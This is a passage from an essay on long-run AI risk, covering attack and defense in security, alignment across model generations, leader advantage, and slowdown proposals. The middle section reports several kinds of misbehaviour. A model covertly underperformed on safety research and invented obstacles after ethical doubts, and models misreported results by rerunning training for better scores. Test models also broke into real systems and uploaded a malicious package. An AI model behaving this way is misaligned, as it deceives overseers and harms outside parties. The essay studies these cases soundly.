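The larger doubt is whether AI will have the right kind of capability. Protecting humanity from unknown dangers requires foresight and judgment about events that may occur once in thousands of years, and nobody can quickly check whether a precaution worked. AI is weakest, and hardest to train, on tasks that lack quick feedback.

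### Attack and defense

Shulman expects technology to protect people from one danger after another. Computer security is an early test of this view, because AI already does much of the work for both attackers and defenders.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project in which its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. Such a proof covers every case within its scope, while ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. For example, one set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

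On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

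A proof can show that a program has no memory errors, but it cannot protect the program's secrets if the encryption is weak. Most encryption relies on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and nobody has proved this for the systems in common use. One mathematical discovery can therefore weaken many programs at once, including those with flawless code, while the proofs have to be done one library at a time.

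Still, this was close to the best way for such a discovery to happen. The companies that found the weaknesses wanted to fix them, and a replacement already existed. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may do the same, and secrecy will protect users only until then. Defenders have to finish replacing the old algorithms before less careful developers can find such weaknesses too.

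Defenders may well win in software over the long run. A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, and good enough AI could find them all or prove that none remain. Programmers keep writing new code, but they could require proof that it has no flaws before anyone runs it. Once a company has a repair, it can copy it to millions of machines almost for free.

None of these advantages carries over to the human body, because nobody can prove it secure against every possible virus or update its defenses overnight. Engineered diseases account for about half of the risk in Ord's estimates once AI is excluded. Air filters and cheap tests may work, but people have to build and install them. The software record is therefore good evidence that AI can make software defense much cheaper, but it is of little use for predicting the balance between attack and defense with physical weapons, and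 even less for weapons nobody has invented yet.

### Alignment from one model to the next

The argument for lasting safety holds only if the danger shrinks quickly with each new generation of AI. Two recent OpenAI models show that a particular fault can grow instead.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

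OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. Openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The model's concealment is more worrying than its reluctance because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

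This fault is a problem for the hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe, because trusted models cannot reliably check their successors if they quietly do safety work badly. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), gave that hope as one of OpenAI's reasons for automating research. The models in Owen and Bye's experiment also misreported their work. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

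Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

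In all four incidents, people made the first mistake and the models then made it worse. The incidents also resemble the asteroid-deflection problem in a small way, because tests meant to measure a danger caused some of the harm themselves.

More hopeful evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, though the training concerned other people's decisions. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits. A model that has learned the reasons for good behavior may therefore behave well in situations its developers did not foresee,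 which is the property a lasting guardian would need most.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods generalize much better than others, while Lindsey described what usually happens. But even the good result was about generalization across situations within the same family of models. A system that had to stay aligned for centuries would also have to pass its aims on to successors of very different designs.

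A single comparison in which a newer model does worse than its predecessor refutes the idea that every aspect of alignment improves with each new model, but a run of good comparisons would prove far less. Ruling out a 1% risk of catastrophe per generation with 95% confidence would take about 300 safe generations. At three generations a year, that is a century, and the calculation assumes that later generations resemble earlier ones. The time-of-perils hypothesis requires a risk much lower than 1%. Testing can help humanity survive this century by finding faults early enough to fix them, but a short record of success cannot show that new faults will stop appearing.

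### Whether anyone could restrain the rest

An aligned system with a large and lasting lead could contain the misaligned ones, but no developer has such a lead now. OpenAI and Anthropic make the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's general capability index, and both companies found the weaknesses in cryptography.

Open-weight models present a harder problem, because anyone can download them and no one can recall them. The best ones are some months behind the leading public models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot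 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so the precaution undid only a small part of the increase.

The power a developer gains from a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer three months ahead has a time horizon 1.8 times as long as its rival's. At six months the ratio is 3.2, and at a year it is 10. As long as growth stays exponential, a constant delay means a constant ratio. If growth accelerates, as the singularity hypothesis predicts, the same delay becomes an ever larger advantage and could give the leader control. If AI plateaus, followers reach the same level a few months later and the advantage disappears.

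Thorstad's critique therefore makes this premise harder to accept. The restraint would have to come from many aligned systems acting together, or from governments. The leading companies have unreleased models, so their lead is larger than the public comparison suggests. But a system that is better at almost everything can still lack the authority to inspect a rival's data center, because outperforming other systems on tests doesn't grant that authority.

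The current gap between leading AI developers and their followers provides very little evidence about later centuries, but it does show that power over AI has so far spread to followers within months. A developer who wanted to act as a benign guardian would have to change that pattern.

### When a slowdown pays

Leaders of the companies building these systems have proposed slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

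OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

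In Thorstad's model, a slowdown can lengthen the perilous period from *N* centuries to *N*′ while lowering the risk in each from *r* to *r*′. Almost all of the value lies in reaching the safe period, so the trade pays when

(1 − *r*′)^*N*′ > (1 − *r*)^*N*

For example, stretching one century at 20% risk into two reduces the total risk only if the risk in each century falls below 10.6%. If the dangerous period doubles in length, the risk per century must roughly halve.

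The same rule applies to years. Suppose AI will bring ten perilous years with a 2% risk in each, and a slowdown would extend that period to 15 years. The third column of the table assumes risk then falls to 0.01% per century. The last column assumes the danger never ends, so risk is 2% a year except during the 15 years of the slowdown.

| Policy | Chance of surviving the 10 or 15 years | Gain if the danger then ends | Gain if it never ends |
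|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown: 10 years at 2% | 81.7% | | |
| 15 years at 1.6% | 78.5% | −320 centuries | 2.7 years |
| 15 years at 1.34% | 81.7% | about zero | 4.5 years |
| 15 years at 1% | 86.0% | 430 centuries | 7.0 years |

The first slowdown in the table is worthwhile if AI danger is permanent, because any reduction in annual risk helps when there is no safe period to postpone. If the danger is brief, as the time-of-perils hypothesis holds, the slowdown is a serious mistake, because it lowers annual risk too little to make up for the extra years of danger.

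This calculation treats the risk from AI as a state risk. Amodei's waiting period makes more sense if AI is mainly a step risk, with the danger coming from each new model. Waiting then adds only the risk from other sources, as with the ten-year delay considered earlier. Ten waits of 90 days would take about two and a half years, and would be worthwhile if they cut the risk from AI from 10% to about 9.8%. If testers used the extra time to find one serious fault like Astra's before the model helped train its successor, that could easily reduce the risk by this much.

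However, the case for a waiting period assumes that rivals wait too. A company that waited alone would lose a six-month lead after two waiting periods, leaving a less careful developer in front. Amodei wants legislation partly for this reason, but American law would not bind Moonshot. A waiting period that covers only some developers might increase the total risk even if it reduces the risk from each of their models.

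The proposal from Altman and Brockman also needs a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Astra's fault grew during that stage of training, so a badly chosen limit could make alignment worse.

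A limit could last much longer than a 90-day wait and still be worthwhile. If the other risks in Ord's estimates continued at about 7.4% a century, stopping short of superintelligence for a hundred years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 2.8%. Under a permanent limit, the other risks would almost certainly destroy humanity eventually, unless weaker AI reduced them. That might still be better than building a superintelligence nobody could control, but it would mean giving up on AI as the way out of the time of perils. Even a hundred-year limit would have to last longer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has so far, and governments would have to enforce it while the technology needed to break it became cheaper.
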